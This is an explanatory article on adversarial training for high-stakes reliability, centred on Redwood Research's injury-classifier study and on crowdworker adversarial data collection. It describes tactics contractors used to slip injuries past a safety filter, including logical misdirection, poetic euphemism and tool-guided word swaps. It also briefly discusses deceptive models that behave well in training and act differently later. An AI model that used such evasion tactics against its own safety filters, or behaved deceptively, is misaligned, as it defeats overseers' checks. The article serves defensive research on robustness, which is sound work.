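# Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability: does robustness transfer to unseen attacks, and what does it cost?

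## What adversarial training is and what high-stakes reliability demands

Adversarial training is a method for making machine-learning models more reliable. Developers search for adversarial examples, which are inputs built or chosen to make the model fail, then attach the correct labels and train the model on them, usually over several rounds. Much of the early work concerned image classifiers, which can mistake one object for another after a change to the picture that no person would notice. Developers now use the method on language models too.

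In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024), Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center call adversarial training the most common remedy for highly undesirable outputs that a model produces only on rare inputs. They add that transfer between different ways of searching for such inputs is generally weak. If so, a developer who has trained away every failure that one team of attackers found may know little about what a second team would find.

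### The training loop

A hypothetical online forum uses a filter that scores each message from 0 to 1 by how likely it is to contain a threat, and blocks everything above 0.5. The developers hire people to write threats that score below 0.5. One writer finds that "I will hurt you" scores 0.97, while "I know which bus your daughter takes" scores 0.08. A second person reads the bus message and confirms that it is a threat. Without this check, the writers would also submit messages that aren't threats, such as a boast about a chess game, and training the filter to treat those as threats would make it worse.

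The developers collect several hundred confirmed failures, add them to the original data and retrain. The bus message now scores 0.9. The writers then attack the new filter and may find that threats phrased as polite advice get through, in which case the developers label those and retrain again. The developers cannot tell from this loop alone whether the filter has learned something about threats or something about buses.

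Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, made the loop cheap enough for a machine to run. An earlier paper by Szegedy and others had already mixed adversarial examples into the training data, but finding each one took a slow optimisation. The faster method uses the loss, a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse. It computes for every pixel whether a brighter or a darker value would raise the loss, and shifts all pixels by the same amount $\varepsilon$ in the damaging direction:

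$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \varepsilon \,\operatorname{sign}\!\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\right)$$

Here $x$ is the image, $y$ its correct label, $\theta$ the model's parameters and $L$ the loss. The gradient $\nabla_x L$ gives the direction in which to change each pixel. During training, Goodfellow and colleagues weighted the losses on the original and attacked images equally, and they continually recomputed the attacks against the current model.

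Adversarial training cut the error rate on attacked images of handwritten digits from 89.4% to 17.9%. Networks trained on images with random noise of the same size still misclassified 86.2% or 90.4% of the attacked digits, depending on the kind of noise, so the benefit came from the search for damaging changes. In one comparison, error on ordinary digits also fell slightly, from 0.94% to 0.84%. But the test used the same attack as the training, and the adversarially trained network's average confidence in its wrong answers was 81.4%.

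Nobody has to label the images this attack produces, either, because people still read a 7 with shifted pixels as a 7. With text, the original label may no longer apply after an edit, because changing one word can turn a threat into a joke.

### The min-max objective

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put attack and training into one formula, of a type that they trace back to the statistician Wald:

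$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \mathcal{D}}\big[\,W_{\theta}(x,y)\,\big], \qquad W_{\theta}(x,y) = \max_{\delta \in \mathcal{S}} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)$$

In this formula, $\delta$ is a change to the input, and $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of changes the attacker may make. The attacker's task is to find the inner maximum, $W_{\theta}(x,y)$, which is the worst loss that any permitted change can cause on one input. $\mathbb{E}$ averages that loss over inputs and labels drawn from $\mathcal{D}$, the distribution of ordinary data. The developer's task is to choose the parameters $\theta$ that make this average as small as possible, which is the outer minimum.

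Mądry and colleagues define $\mathcal{S}$ so that the attacker can change each pixel by no more than a fixed amount. If the loss is small for all such changes, no permitted attack works, whoever devised it. This guarantee does not extend to changes outside $\mathcal{S}$, such as rotating the picture. *Optimization Problems for Machine Learning* (2019), a survey, likewise notes that adding adversarial examples to the training data gives no guarantee against novel kinds of attack. The formula also averages over inputs, so it rules out a few inputs on which an attacker does great damage only when its value is close to zero.

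No one can compute the inner maximum exactly for a large network either. Mądry and colleagues approximated it with projected gradient descent, which takes many small steps of the kind Goodfellow used and, after each one, pulls the image back inside the permitted set. They restarted this search from 100,000 random points for each of a handful of images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better, but granted that isolated points with higher loss might exist. Under the strongest attacks they tried, their best networks still correctly classified more than 89% of digits and 46% of the images in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs.

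For the forum filter, even writing down $\mathcal{S}$ is hard, because a threat can be worded in any way and the attacker has no reason to stay close to an original message.

### What high-stakes reliability asks for

*Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022), a study from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, addresses the wide-open case. It defines high-stakes reliability as avoiding even a single catastrophic failure in deployment while still doing the intended task well. The setting includes a measure of average performance on the task, a notion of catastrophic failure, and an overseer who can recognise a catastrophe in any example during training but may be too expensive to consult on every output afterwards. A company might pay people to examine a few tens of thousands of outputs closely, but not hundreds of millions.

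The average-case measure is needed because a filter could prevent every catastrophe by blocking everything, as Ziegler points out in Filan's interview *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler*. The study assumes that checking outputs takes substantial effort, since otherwise the company could check each one before using it, and that the overseer can recognise failures, since otherwise there would be no labels to train on. It leaves aside the difficulty of judging outputs that people do not understand, which Ziegler regards as a separate half of the problem of getting advanced AI to behave as intended.

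Much of this comes from the AI researcher Paul Christiano. He proposed Ziegler and colleagues' project, and they cite his essay "Worst-case guarantees" (2019) among their sources for using adversarial training for this purpose. *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*, an essay written with his guidance, describes his version, in which an adversary searches for inputs that make a model behave unacceptably and training penalises the model for that behaviour. "Unacceptable" covers much less than "wrong", since honest mistakes are acceptable and so is doing nothing of interest. Christiano hoped that a model would be good enough if it did well on average and always behaved acceptably, and that requiring it to always behave acceptably would not make a hard problem much harder.

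High-stakes reliability requires more than a good average. A model that fails once in 100,000 outputs would be excellent for most products, but it would still fail about 1,000 times over 100 million outputs. That estimate assumes that the inputs in use resemble those in the test, and an adversary who has found one failing input can send it repeatedly. Wu and Hilton point out that rare inputs can become much more likely when the distribution shifts, especially when an adversary chooses the shift. DeepMind (2019) similarly distinguishes average-case performance, which an ordinary test set reveals, from robustness, which requires acceptable performance in the worst case.

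Such attacks on language models commonly take one of two forms. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a chat model to produce what its developers trained it to refuse. A prompt injection is a set of instructions, hidden in material the model reads, such as a web page or an email, that diverts the model from its user's task.

Ordinary adversarial training can repair only failures that someone manages to trigger, and no search for concrete inputs may be able to find some of them. *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* gives the example of a model that misbehaves only when it sees the prime factors of RSA-2048, a large number that nobody is known to have factored. No adversary could construct that input during training, but someone might publish the factors years after deployment. For such cases, Christiano suggested letting the adversary describe a dangerous situation without constructing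 it. The example assumes a deceptive model, one that behaves well in training so that it can act differently later. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* also treats such deception as a particularly dangerous case in which adversarial training might fail.

Very low failure rates are hard to measure, so Ziegler and colleagues propose two proxies. The first is the failure rate on inputs that attackers wrote to cause failures. The second is the difficulty of finding a new failure. For human attackers, this is measured as the time to break, which is the average working time they need to find one accepted failure. Studies of automated attacks more often report an attack success rate, which is the share of either attempts or attacked tasks that produce the failure. This rate is hard to interpret without knowing which share it is and how many tries the attacker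 had.

### Thresholds and the two kinds of error

A filter makes a false negative when it lets a harmful item through and a false positive when it blocks a harmless one. Which error it makes more often depends on the threshold, the score above which it blocks. The counts below come from the study by Ziegler and colleagues, whose final classifier blocks story continuations in which a character is injured. They tested it on 100,033 ordinary, unaltered continuations at a threshold of 0.0018 on a scale from 0 to 1. The figures marked "about" are calculated from their published percentage.

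| | Blocked | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injurious | 2,445 | 2 (false negatives) | 2,447 |
| Harmless | about 23,900 (false positives) | about 73,700 | 97,586 |

The false negative rate is the share of injurious items that the filter let through, 2 in 2,447 or about 0.08%. The false positive rate is the share of harmless items it blocked, 24.5%. Lowering the threshold would move items from "let through" to "blocked" in both rows of the table, so it could catch the last two injuries only at the risk of blocking more harmless text. Raising it would do the reverse. Each rate is therefore hard to interpret without the other, and a developer can make a filter look safer after adversarial training just by lowering its threshold.

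A false positive rate of 24.5% may hardly matter for a story generator, because the program can keep drawing continuations until one passes. A chat user whose harmless question is refused has no such remedy, so over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests, is the usual drawback of hardening chat models. It is one form of loss in in-distribution performance, which is how well a model handles the ordinary inputs it is meant for. Image researchers usually measure in-distribution performance as clean accuracy, the share of unattacked images that a model classifies correctly.

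The "let through" column also shows how far a very good filter can be from high-stakes reliability. Two of the roughly 73,700 continuations it accepted contained injuries, or about one in 37,000. At that rate, 100 million accepted continuations would contain about 2,700 injuries, though this estimate is rough because it rests on two events.

### Five degrees of "unseen"

None of those 100,033 continuations was an attack. We learn little from the claim that a model also resists unseen attacks unless we know how they differ from the ones in training. They can differ in five ways, which the forum filter illustrates.

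1. **New examples of the trained attack.** The same writers, under the same instructions, produce threats that were not in the training data.
2. **The same attack made stronger.** The writers get ten hours per threat where they used to get one. With images, the program may shift each pixel further.
3. **A different attack making the same kind of change.** The writers had reworded threats by hand, and now a program rewords them. With images, a new algorithm works under the old limit per pixel.
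4. **A different kind of attack.** Someone misspells the threat, translates it, or spreads it over four messages. With images, someone rotates the picture.
5. **An attacker who adapts to the trained model.** Once the developers have fixed their defence, someone studies that particular filter and designs or optimises an attack against it.

The first four degrees run roughly from near to far. Adaptation is separate and can combine with any of them. For instance, Goodfellow and colleagues computed their test attacks on the hardened network itself, so the attacks were adaptive, but they made the same kind of change that the network had been trained on. Mądry and colleagues conjectured that a network trained against one strong gradient attack will withstand other gradient attacks under the same limit. This conjecture concerns the third degree and implies nothing about the fourth.

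Robustness transfers when training a model on one attack also makes it resistant to another. The literature also uses "transfer" to describe an attack that is built on one model and fools a second. Goodfellow and colleagues report this kind of transfer too, finding that adversarial examples computed on their original network still produced a 19.6% error rate on the adversarially trained one.

An experiment on adversarial training therefore has to establish three things: whether robustness transferred to unseen attacks, and how different those attacks were from the ones in training; how much the training worsened performance on ordinary inputs, at a comparable threshold; and who or what carried out the attacks. The last is easy to overlook. Red-teaming, the deliberate attack on a system to find its failures before others do, may be done by contractors with an afternoon each, specialists with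 months, or a program with access to the model's gradients. If the search finds no failures, the result is as much evidence about the attacker's abilities as about the model.

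## Redwood Research's injury classifier: the contractor experiment and its reassessment

Redwood Research wanted to build a story generator that, as far as anyone could tell, never wrote an injury into a story. Daniel Ziegler (dmz 2022), who led the team, writes in *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* that success would probably have produced the first deep-learning system to avoid, with extremely high reliability, a catastrophe that is hard to define formally. The project fell well short of that, but it used paid human attackers to measure how much harder adversarial training made a classifier to fool. The team also published enough examples and error counts for others to judge where the gains came from.

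### The generator and the filter

The system used a language model with 2.7 billion parameters, the generator, to continue fan fiction. Given three sentences of a story, called the prompt, the generator wrote one more sentence, called the completion. A classifier with 304 million parameters then used both to score how likely the completion was to add an injury. The system generated completions until one scored below the threshold, stopping after 100 attempts. Ziegler and colleagues trained only the classifier to resist attacks and left the generator unchanged.

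Redwood's researchers chose injuries arbitrarily, as a stand-in for catastrophe that non-experts could recognise and small models could handle. Their definition covered any new injury to a living person or animal, even a bruise or cut, on the most natural reading of the completion. It also covered illness, death, and any sign that an injury already in the prompt was worse than it had seemed. A completion could therefore count as a catastrophe merely because a character alluded to someone's death.

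Only about 2.4% of ordinary completions contained an injury. To give the classifier more examples of injuries, the team searched for likely ones with handwritten rules, such as "sliced" appearing with "sword" but not "bread", and paid contractors to label the results. Contractors could also answer "Unsure", which the team counted as injurious in training so that the classifier would err on the side of caution. This yielded 166,210 labelled snippets (each a prompt and its completion), of which 10% were injurious.

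The generator was trained mostly on stories about Alex Rider, a teenage spy, because of a sorting mistake early in the project. Ziegler conceded to Filan that the tests on ordinary text may therefore cover only a particular range of injuries.

### Three ways to attack it

The team relied on human attackers because no program could check whether an altered sentence still described an injury. Ziegler told Filan that if another model could have done that, the team should have used it as the classifier. The published automated attacks the team tried were often weak, and an attempt to train a language model as the adversary failed.

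In its first blog post on the study, Redwood Research had argued that such a model adversary could not work. If the adversary and the classifier started from the same base model, they would have roughly the same knowledge, so the classifier should be able to detect any injury that the adversary could reliably generate. Filan objected that people would label the adversary's output, which would add new information. Ziegler agreed that the argument was overstated and that such a model could be useful for exploring, but he still doubted that it could reliably produce failures.

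In the first attack, contractors wrote prompts and completions from scratch while watching the classifier's score. They could submit a snippet once it scored below 0.05 and they believed it contained an injury. Ziegler and colleagues did not require completions that the generator was likely to produce, because this would have slowed the contractors down and because, they argued, a future AI system trying to get around a filter would not restrict itself to likely sentences.

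The second attack paraphrased the handwritten snippets from the first. The team showed GPT-3, a much larger language model, a few examples of paraphrasing and had it reword each snippet until the classifier had accepted five to ten versions, which contractors then labelled. Most were not injurious, but people can check a sentence much faster than they can write one, so the method still produced data quickly.

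For the third attack, contractors used a tool to edit an ordinary injurious snippet. The tool highlighted the words the score was most sensitive to. When contractors clicked on a word, it listed plausible replacements, ranked by how much each would lower the score.

Ziegler and colleagues document one such session, a 23-minute attack on a classifier trained on handwritten attacks. The original snippet, in which a narrator expects to search through more than a hundred bodies in one building, scored 0.67. The attacker replaced a pair of binoculars with a rifle and changed other words that had little to do with the dead, which lowered the score to 0.066 within 15 minutes. Near the end, the narrator was "tearing around like a hundred mummified rotting bodies", and the submitted version scored 0.002.

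| Attack | Snippets for training | Share labelled injurious |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten | 1,492 | 46% |
| GPT-3 paraphrases | 12,514 | 21% |
| Tool-assisted rewrites | 4,904 | 62% |

The training data also included the harmless snippets, correctly labeled, which should have made the classifier less likely to block everything that looked like an attack.

For the final comparison, the team trained four classifiers. The baseline was trained only on the original story data. The second, +manual, was also trained on the handwritten snippets, and the third, +paraphrases, added GPT-3's rewordings. The fourth, +tool-assisted, was trained on every kind of data. For each adversarial snippet it added, the team removed a random original one. This kept every training set at 166,210 snippets, so any gain came from the kind of data, not the amount. Adversarial snippets made up about 11% of the fourth classifier's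 training set.

### Time to break

Contractors then attacked all four classifiers with the tool. Each contractor worked on one randomly chosen classifier per day, without knowing which it was, and so had time to learn its particular weaknesses. Two other contractors checked every submission, and a third settled disagreements. In a smaller experiment, contractors attacked the baseline and the final classifier without the tool. Ziegler and colleagues report these average times to break, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets:

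| | Baseline | Final classifier |
|---|---|---|
| With the tool | 13 minutes (12–14) | 26 minutes (24–29) |
| Without the tool | 20 minutes (16–24) | 44 minutes (31–67) |

Adversarial training doubled the time contractors needed to break the classifier with the tool and increased it by a factor of 2.2 without the tool, though the interval for the second figure runs from 1.5 to 3.5. The improvement is almost certainly real, but it is small by the standard of high-stakes reliability. In four hours, the average contractor would still break the final classifier about nine times with the tool, or five times without it.

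The tool helped less than the team first believed. In an informal trial, a single contractor managed one success every 20 minutes with the tool and one every three and a half hours without it, about a tenfold difference. In the larger experiment, the factor was 1.5 for the baseline classifier and 1.7 for the final one. dmz guesses that the advantage would be much bigger for blatant injuries, which take many rounds of substitution to disguise, but the team did not measure this.

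In a second test, the team sorted the rewrites from these attacks by the classifier they had targeted and ran each set through the other three. Every rewrite fools its own target, because the tool accepted only those that did. Classifiers with more adversarial training missed fewer injuries in the sets aimed at other classifiers. Later classifiers caught most of the rewrites aimed at earlier ones, but the earlier ones missed most of those aimed at later ones. Redwood Research concluded that adversarial training had repaired weaknesses without introducing many new ones. The data support this, because if training had only moved the weaknesses around, the baseline would often have caught rewrites aimed at the final classifier.

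One researcher also rated how egregious the failures were in ten snippets per classifier, from 1 (no injury) to 10 (a specific injury of the greatest severity), without knowing which classifier each snippet had targeted. Ziegler and colleagues found that failures of the classifiers with more adversarial training were somewhat less egregious on average. In the worst snippet from the baseline's sample, one character tells another to look at his hand and adds that it is his only one. In the worst from the final classifier's sample, a woman who has just died sees her father smiling at her in the afterlife, which implies that he is dead too. The trend is consistent with the time-to-break results, but it is based on 40 ratings by one person.

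A labelling mistake affects all of these results. Because of a misunderstanding with the vendor, the people who checked the test rewrites could not answer "Unsure", and many borderline snippets were confirmed as injuries. Contractors tended to write more of these snippets against the more robust classifiers. The mistake may therefore have hidden part of the benefit, since the time needed to find an unmistakable injury could have more than doubled, though nobody measured it systematically.

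### How new the attacks were

The doubling is weak evidence about unseen attacks. By the time of the test, the final classifier had trained on both handwritten snippets and tool-assisted rewrites, so contractors were producing new examples of attack types it had already trained on, the first of the five degrees set out earlier. The contractors adapted to the classifier because they could watch its score while they worked, which made the test harder than one with a fixed list of examples, but the instructions, the tool and many of the tricks were the same as in training.

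The evidence on transfer comes from two classifiers, +manual and +paraphrases, that had never been trained on tool-assisted rewrites. The tool-assisted attack was unseen in the third degree, because contractors searched in a new way for the same kind of failure and could still write anything. They took longer to break +manual than the baseline, and longer still to break +paraphrases, though less than the 26 minutes they needed for the final classifier. Ziegler and colleagues infer that the attacks have "some shared surface area".

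Some robustness therefore transferred, but the improvement was less than a doubling, and the two kinds of attack were similar. Paid contractors produced both the handwritten snippets and the rewrites, in English and under one definition of injury. The study did not test other kinds of attack, such as an injury described in another language or spread over several completions.

### Ordinary inputs and the strict threshold

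All four classifiers performed almost equally well on the 100,033 ordinary completions described in the previous section.

| Classifier | Threshold | Injuries missed, of 2,447 | Harmless completions blocked | Quality of output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.00174 | 2 | 25.5% | 49.3% |
| +manual | 0.00208 | 3 | 27.0% | 49.6% |
| +paraphrases | 0.00174 | 2 | 27.8% | 49.2% |
| +tool-assisted | 0.0018 | 2 | 24.5% | 49.4% |

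"Quality" is the share of comparisons in which people preferred the filtered system's completion to an unfiltered one from the generator, with ties counting as half. A filter with no effect on quality would score 50%. Each figure in the table has a margin of error of about 0.7 percentage points.

The team chose the thresholds to produce these quality scores, so the scores alone cannot show whether adversarial training made the classifier worse. For each classifier, the team used the lowest threshold at which it could be 95% confident that quality stayed above 48%. If adversarial training had made the classifier worse, the classifier would have missed more injuries or needed a higher threshold to maintain quality, but neither happened. Two or three misses are too few to rule out a moderate difference, so Ziegler and colleagues also compared the classifiers at higher thresholds, where all of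 them miss more injuries. They again found no meaningful difference.

The only sign of a loss in performance is small. Out of 5,000 prompts, 13 had no completion that passed the final classifier in 100 attempts, compared with 4 for the baseline. On this task, then, the team could replace 11% of the original training data with adversarial snippets and lose almost no performance on ordinary inputs.

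The final classifier was not measurably better than the baseline on ordinary inputs either. The estimated share of injurious sentences in the filtered output was 0.003% with the baseline and 0.002% with the final classifier, a difference well within the error of the estimates.

The four classifiers missed only four different snippets between them, and the researchers considered just one of these clearly injurious, a passing reference to a dead character called Alex. The final classifier caught that snippet, which the other three had missed, but it missed one they had caught, in which someone tells a man called Logan that he "didn't look so good" the last time they met. The researchers thought Logan might have been drunk rather than injured.

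Most of the system's reliability on ordinary text came from the strict threshold. The baseline classifier, which had no adversarial training, cut the share of injurious sentences roughly 800-fold, from about 2.4% to 0.003%. Its threshold was 0.00174, so it blocked any completion to which it assigned even a 1 in 570 chance of injury. The strict threshold also blocked a great deal of harmless text. The +manual classifier, for example, blocked a sentence about a large red button on the back of a truck.

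The program discarded 50–60% of the completions it drew, and readers barely noticed, because a story can continue in so many ways. Ziegler told Filan that he would not expect to be able to set such a cautious threshold on tasks that leave less freedom, such as Filan's example of winning a game of Go. The team also judged quality one sentence at a time, and Ziegler and colleagues acknowledge that the filter might do more damage to a longer story built up sentence by sentence.

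### Habryka's objection

Redwood Research presented the results in its first post as progress towards techniques that might substantially reduce the likelihood of deceptive AI systems. In the comments, Oliver Habryka asked whether the method had worked. He had hoped for an approach that would make failures many orders of magnitude harder to find, so that a person without tools could not find one, but the effort needed to find them had only doubled. He wrote that a series of doublings might eventually amount to a safety guarantee, but that the first is probably much easier to achieve than the ones after it.

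Ziegler replied that he too had hoped for more, but he thought the classifier was quite robust compared with ordinary machine-learning models. He guessed that someone without the tool would need at least several hours to find a "crisp" failure. He thought the team had made more progress on attack than on defence. He also blamed the size of the model and the dataset, since 4,900 labelled rewrites are not many for a classifier with 304 million parameters, and a larger model should learn more from each one.

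In the later measurement, contractors without the tool took 44 minutes on average to break the classifier. This supports Habryka's main point, because the average was still under an hour and further doublings would require further improvements. It does not refute Ziegler's guess, because most of the failures that contractors found were far from crisp.

### What the team concluded afterwards

In September 2022 the team withdrew its earlier, more favourable account. dmz calls the first post's tone too positive and regrets the misleading impression it gave. The system still failed on randomly drawn prompts, adversarial training had not reduced that failure rate, and blatant failures remained.

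A researcher using the tool had found an unmistakable failure in about 40 minutes. In the text, after some gentle talk about flowers and a garden, a man's eyes explode and he "died instantly". The classifier put the chance of an injury at 0.10%, below its threshold of 0.18%. Contractors had needed 26 minutes on average to find a failure of any kind, usually an ambiguous one, so the researcher took only about 50% longer to find a clear one. But this is a single case, and the post gives no comparable time for the baseline, so we cannot tell whether adversarial training slowed the researcher down.

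In the comments, Quintin Pope reported that GPT-3 missed the injury in this example when asked about it directly but found it when prompted to go through the passage step by step. Nate Thomas, who co-wrote the study, was not surprised that another model could classify the text correctly, since the researcher had tailored the text to Redwood's classifier. He argued that the relevant question was how easily someone with the tool could find failures in the other model. Pope agreed that this would be worth testing.

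#### A classifier that did not fit its own training data

The team then found that the classifier had hardly learned its adversarial data in the usual sense. At a threshold of 0.5, it classified more than 99% of the held-out tool-assisted rewrites in the validation set as harmless. Yet contractors had labelled 79% of the training rewrites as injurious, according to dmz. Ziegler and colleagues put this share at 62%. The higher figure may include the "Unsure" answers, which the team treated as injurious during training, but neither source explains the difference.

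The result is striking on either figure, because a classifier that had learned only to recognise tool-assisted rewrites could have scored them all above 0.5 and been right more often than not. dmz attributes the failure to small models that could not learn much from roughly 6,000 adversarial examples.

At the strict threshold, however, the final classifier missed very few of the same validation rewrites. Both results are possible if training raised the scores of such text from below 0.002 to a value still well under 0.5. That increase was enough to block many attacks, but it suggests a slight general shift in scores more than an ability to recognize the injuries.

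#### What the contractors had reason to write

The team also criticized the contractors' examples. It had told contractors to push the classifier's score as low as possible while keeping the snippet injurious, so they wrote examples close to the edge of the definition. In one typical rewrite, a woman who has just struggled to slit someone's throat shrugs that another character "made it look so damned easy yesterday", which implies an earlier killing without describing it. dmz does not blame the contractors, and is not surprised that training on such cases did not fix the blatant failures. He thinks the project would have had a better chance if it had rewarded contractors for the most egregious failures they could find.

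The contractors also reused tactics that worked and tried variations on them. Surge AI, a data-labelling company that supplied attackers for the project, had picked people with a background in creative writing, some understanding of AI, and patience. The contractors' first ideas, such as euphemisms and double negatives, failed. They had more success with what the company calls logical misdirection, in which the writer states what must happen to prevent an injury and then reports that it did not happen. Poetic description, such as "wine-colored wetness" for blood, also worked.

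Frequent retraining might have blocked such tactics one after another, but the team updated the classifier only once while collecting tool-assisted rewrites. According to Ziegler and colleagues, that update raised the average time per example from 13 to 22 minutes, so it made the contractors' work harder. dmz would have preferred to collect many small batches and train a new model after each, to force the contractors into parts of the problem that they never reached.

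The threshold used during collection was another weakness. For training data, the team accepted any snippet that scored below 0.05, because a stricter limit would have yielded fewer examples. In the final tests, a snippet had to score below about 0.002 to pass the classifier. Many of the "failures" in the training data may have been snippets that the finished system would have blocked, and Ziegler and colleagues concede that the data may not represent the finished system's failures well.

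#### Telltale signs

dmz's most damaging suspicion is that much of the apparent doubling came from the classifier learning to recognise telltale signs of the team's attacks and block text that carried them, without necessarily becoming more robust to anything else. A tool that swaps words to lower a score could leave such signs. The sentence about rotting bodies in the documented session is an example, since few people would write it unprompted.

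Several of the study's results fit this hypothesis. Scores for adversarial text rose just enough to clear the threshold, while performance on ordinary text did not change. The +manual and +paraphrases classifiers improved against the tool-assisted attack, which counts somewhat against the hypothesis, because they had never trained on text made with the tool and cannot have learned features specific to it. They could still have learned patterns common to all of the contractors' writing, such as hinting at things instead of stating them plainly.

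A good test would have been to time new attackers with different habits against both the baseline and the final classifier. If the gain came from recognising telltale signs in the contractors' attacks, it should have shrunk or disappeared. dmz argues that more rounds of training might also have removed the problem, because recognisable attacks would no longer get past the classifier and contractors would have to write text that looked like ordinary fan fiction.

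#### The choice of task

The team also came to regret its choice of task. With such a broad definition of injury, a classifier could fail just because it did not understand a sentence. A larger model would have done better, but that would have taught the team little about its main concern, preventing deliberate misbehaviour by a capable system. Ziegler told Filan that he wished the team had judged the classifier by a narrow definition and trained it on a wider one, to leave a margin of safety. dmz would also count only vividly described injuries and train the generator itself to avoid them. A weak generator would then almost never fail, because describing an injury vividly takes skill.

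Because the team regrets so many of its choices, it does not consider the project a proper negative result. dmz concludes only that developers should not expect to achieve robustness on hard tasks while making many mistakes, and that the study gives little evidence about easier tasks or better execution. This is a fair reading of the failures, and the same caution applies to the successes. The doubling may come partly from telltale signs, so it cannot show that adversarial training works on attacks of a different kind.

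Making all of these changes would have meant starting almost from scratch, so the team turned to simpler tasks where a program can check for failures. That work had already begun when Ziegler spoke to Filan in August 2022, and he mentioned some very preliminary results on attacks inspired by studying a model's internal workings. The September post describes the team's goals for the work but reports no results. The goals included learning whether training on weak attacks protects a model against stronger ones and how often developers need to update the model.

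## Controlled studies of data written by crowdworkers to fool a model

The injury study could not settle whether a model trained on text written to fool it learns anything beyond the writers' habits. Between 2019 and 2021, language researchers had tested this with many more writers and on simpler tasks, such as answering questions about a paragraph. Unlike Redwood's study, several of theirs also had a comparison group of people who wrote for the same task without trying to fool a model. The researchers used language models such as BERT and RoBERTa, which are trained on general text and then fine-tuned (trained further) for one narrow task. These models are far weaker than current ones, so their scores are out of date.

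In adversarial data collection, a worker reads a passage and writes a question or statement about it while a live model responds on the screen. If the model gets it wrong, the worker earns a bonus, and other workers check that the model was wrong. In one study, a worker read that Michael Faraday's father was the third of ten children, and fooled the model with the true statement that Michael had at least nine uncles or aunts. Several of the studies used Dynabench, an online platform for collecting such examples.

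Dinan, Humeau and colleagues (2019), in *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety*, applied the method to a safety problem three years before Redwood did. People tried to write offensive messages that a classifier would accept as safe. The researchers trained the classifier on the messages that got through, then repeated the cycle. Because existing classifiers recognise profanity, these messages contained less of it than earlier datasets did. They relied more on figurative language, negation and knowledge of the world, much as Redwood's contractors later turned to poetic description. Classifiers trained on the messages were harder to fool with new examples of the same attack, which is robustness in the first degree. This result does not show how such training affects a model on text that nobody wrote to fool it.

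### A randomised comparison

Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021), in *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, randomly assigned 741 question writers to three groups. One group earned a 15-cent bonus for each question that BERT answered wrongly, another earned the same bonus for each question that ELECTRA, a newer model, answered wrongly, and the third wrote questions without a model. Everyone also earned a base fee of 75 cents for five questions. All three groups used the same 10,000 passages, each the first 100 words of a Wikipedia article. The study took seven months, cost about $50,000 and produced over 150,000 questions.

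Without random assignment, the adversarial questions might have been better because more inventive people chose that task. Comparisons between new adversarial questions and an older dataset have a similar problem, because the passages, instructions and pay may all differ. Random assignment makes such explanations unlikely, but the study cannot separate the effect of the live model from that of the bonus that came with it.

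The study does separate trying to fool a model from succeeding. For each passage on which at least one question had fooled BERT, Kaushik and colleagues put all the successful questions into one training set. The second set had the same number of questions per passage, drawn at random from everything the adversarial group had written about it, successful or not. The third had the same number from the standard group. Each set contained about 11,300 questions. Kaushik and colleagues fine-tuned BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA ten times each on every set.

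They tested the models on three adversarial sets from an earlier study and on twelve outside sets, mostly of ordinary questions, with sources ranging from biomedicine to trivia. The table averages the published scores over each group of test sets. Each score is the percentage of answers that exactly matched the correct one.

| Model and test sets | Trained on successful questions | Trained on a random sample of attempts | Trained on standard questions |
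|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, adversarial | 16.9 | 19.5 | 17.7 |
| BERT, outside | 23.4 | 30.2 | 33.2 |
| RoBERTa, adversarial | 32.8 | 33.5 | 24.3 |
| RoBERTa, outside | 38.0 | 42.6 | 43.9 |
| ELECTRA, adversarial | 20.6 | 24.0 | 20.6 |
| ELECTRA, outside | 29.5 | 34.5 | 35.9 |

Training on adversarial questions usually improved scores on the adversarial sets, though only RoBERTa gained much. ELECTRA gained nothing on these sets from questions written to fool ELECTRA itself. On the outside sets, all three models generally did best after training on standard questions and worst after training only on questions that had fooled BERT. For BERT, the advantage of standard questions was statistically significant on nine of the twelve sets. One exception was DROP, which requires much numerical reasoning. RoBERTa scored 34.1% on it after training on questions that had fooled a model and 24.4% after training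 on standard ones. Workers had also written DROP to fool a model, so this result fits the pattern of adversarial questions helping on adversarial sets.

The losses may be due to the kinds of question people wrote. Of 1,130 standard questions, 148 began with "when" and 220 with "who", compared with only 50 and 159 of the 1,130 questions that had fooled BERT. Kaushik and colleagues suggest that BERT was good at questions about dates and people, and that writers noticed this and asked about other things. Training a model only on its failures therefore gives it fewer of the questions that people ask when they are not trying to trick it.

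### Stronger models in the loop

The drop in scores on ordinary questions also depends on which model the workers have to beat. *Beat the AI* (Bartolo, Roberts and colleagues, 2020) collected 10,000 training questions against each of three models, BERT, RoBERTa and the older, weaker BiDAF. Workers had to keep trying until the model failed. The researchers then trained new copies of RoBERTa separately on each set and on 10,000 ordinary questions about the same passages from SQuAD, a standard collection. The scores below are F1 scores, which give partial credit when an answer shares words with the correct one.

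| RoBERTa trained on | Score on ordinary SQuAD questions | Score on Natural Questions, another ordinary set | Score on questions written to beat RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SQuAD questions | 82.8 | 62.8 | 22.1 |
| Questions that beat BiDAF | 80.0 | 66.9 | 39.9 |
| Questions that beat BERT | 75.1 | 63.6 | 38.8 |
| Questions that beat RoBERTa | 72.1 | 61.6 | 41.0 |

Training on questions written against the weakest model produced almost all of the gain on the hardest test and lowered the SQuAD score by less than three points, compared with almost eleven for questions written against RoBERTa itself. Bartolo and colleagues think workers have to move further from ordinary questions to fool a stronger model. The questions that beat RoBERTa were also harder for people, with non-experts scoring 73.7 on them and 78.5 on those that beat BiDAF.

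Some of the failures that workers found were specific to one training run. When BERT was retrained on the same data with a different random seed, it correctly answered 19.7% of the validation questions that the original had got wrong. A developer who trains on such failures is therefore partly fixing weaknesses that the next version might not have had.

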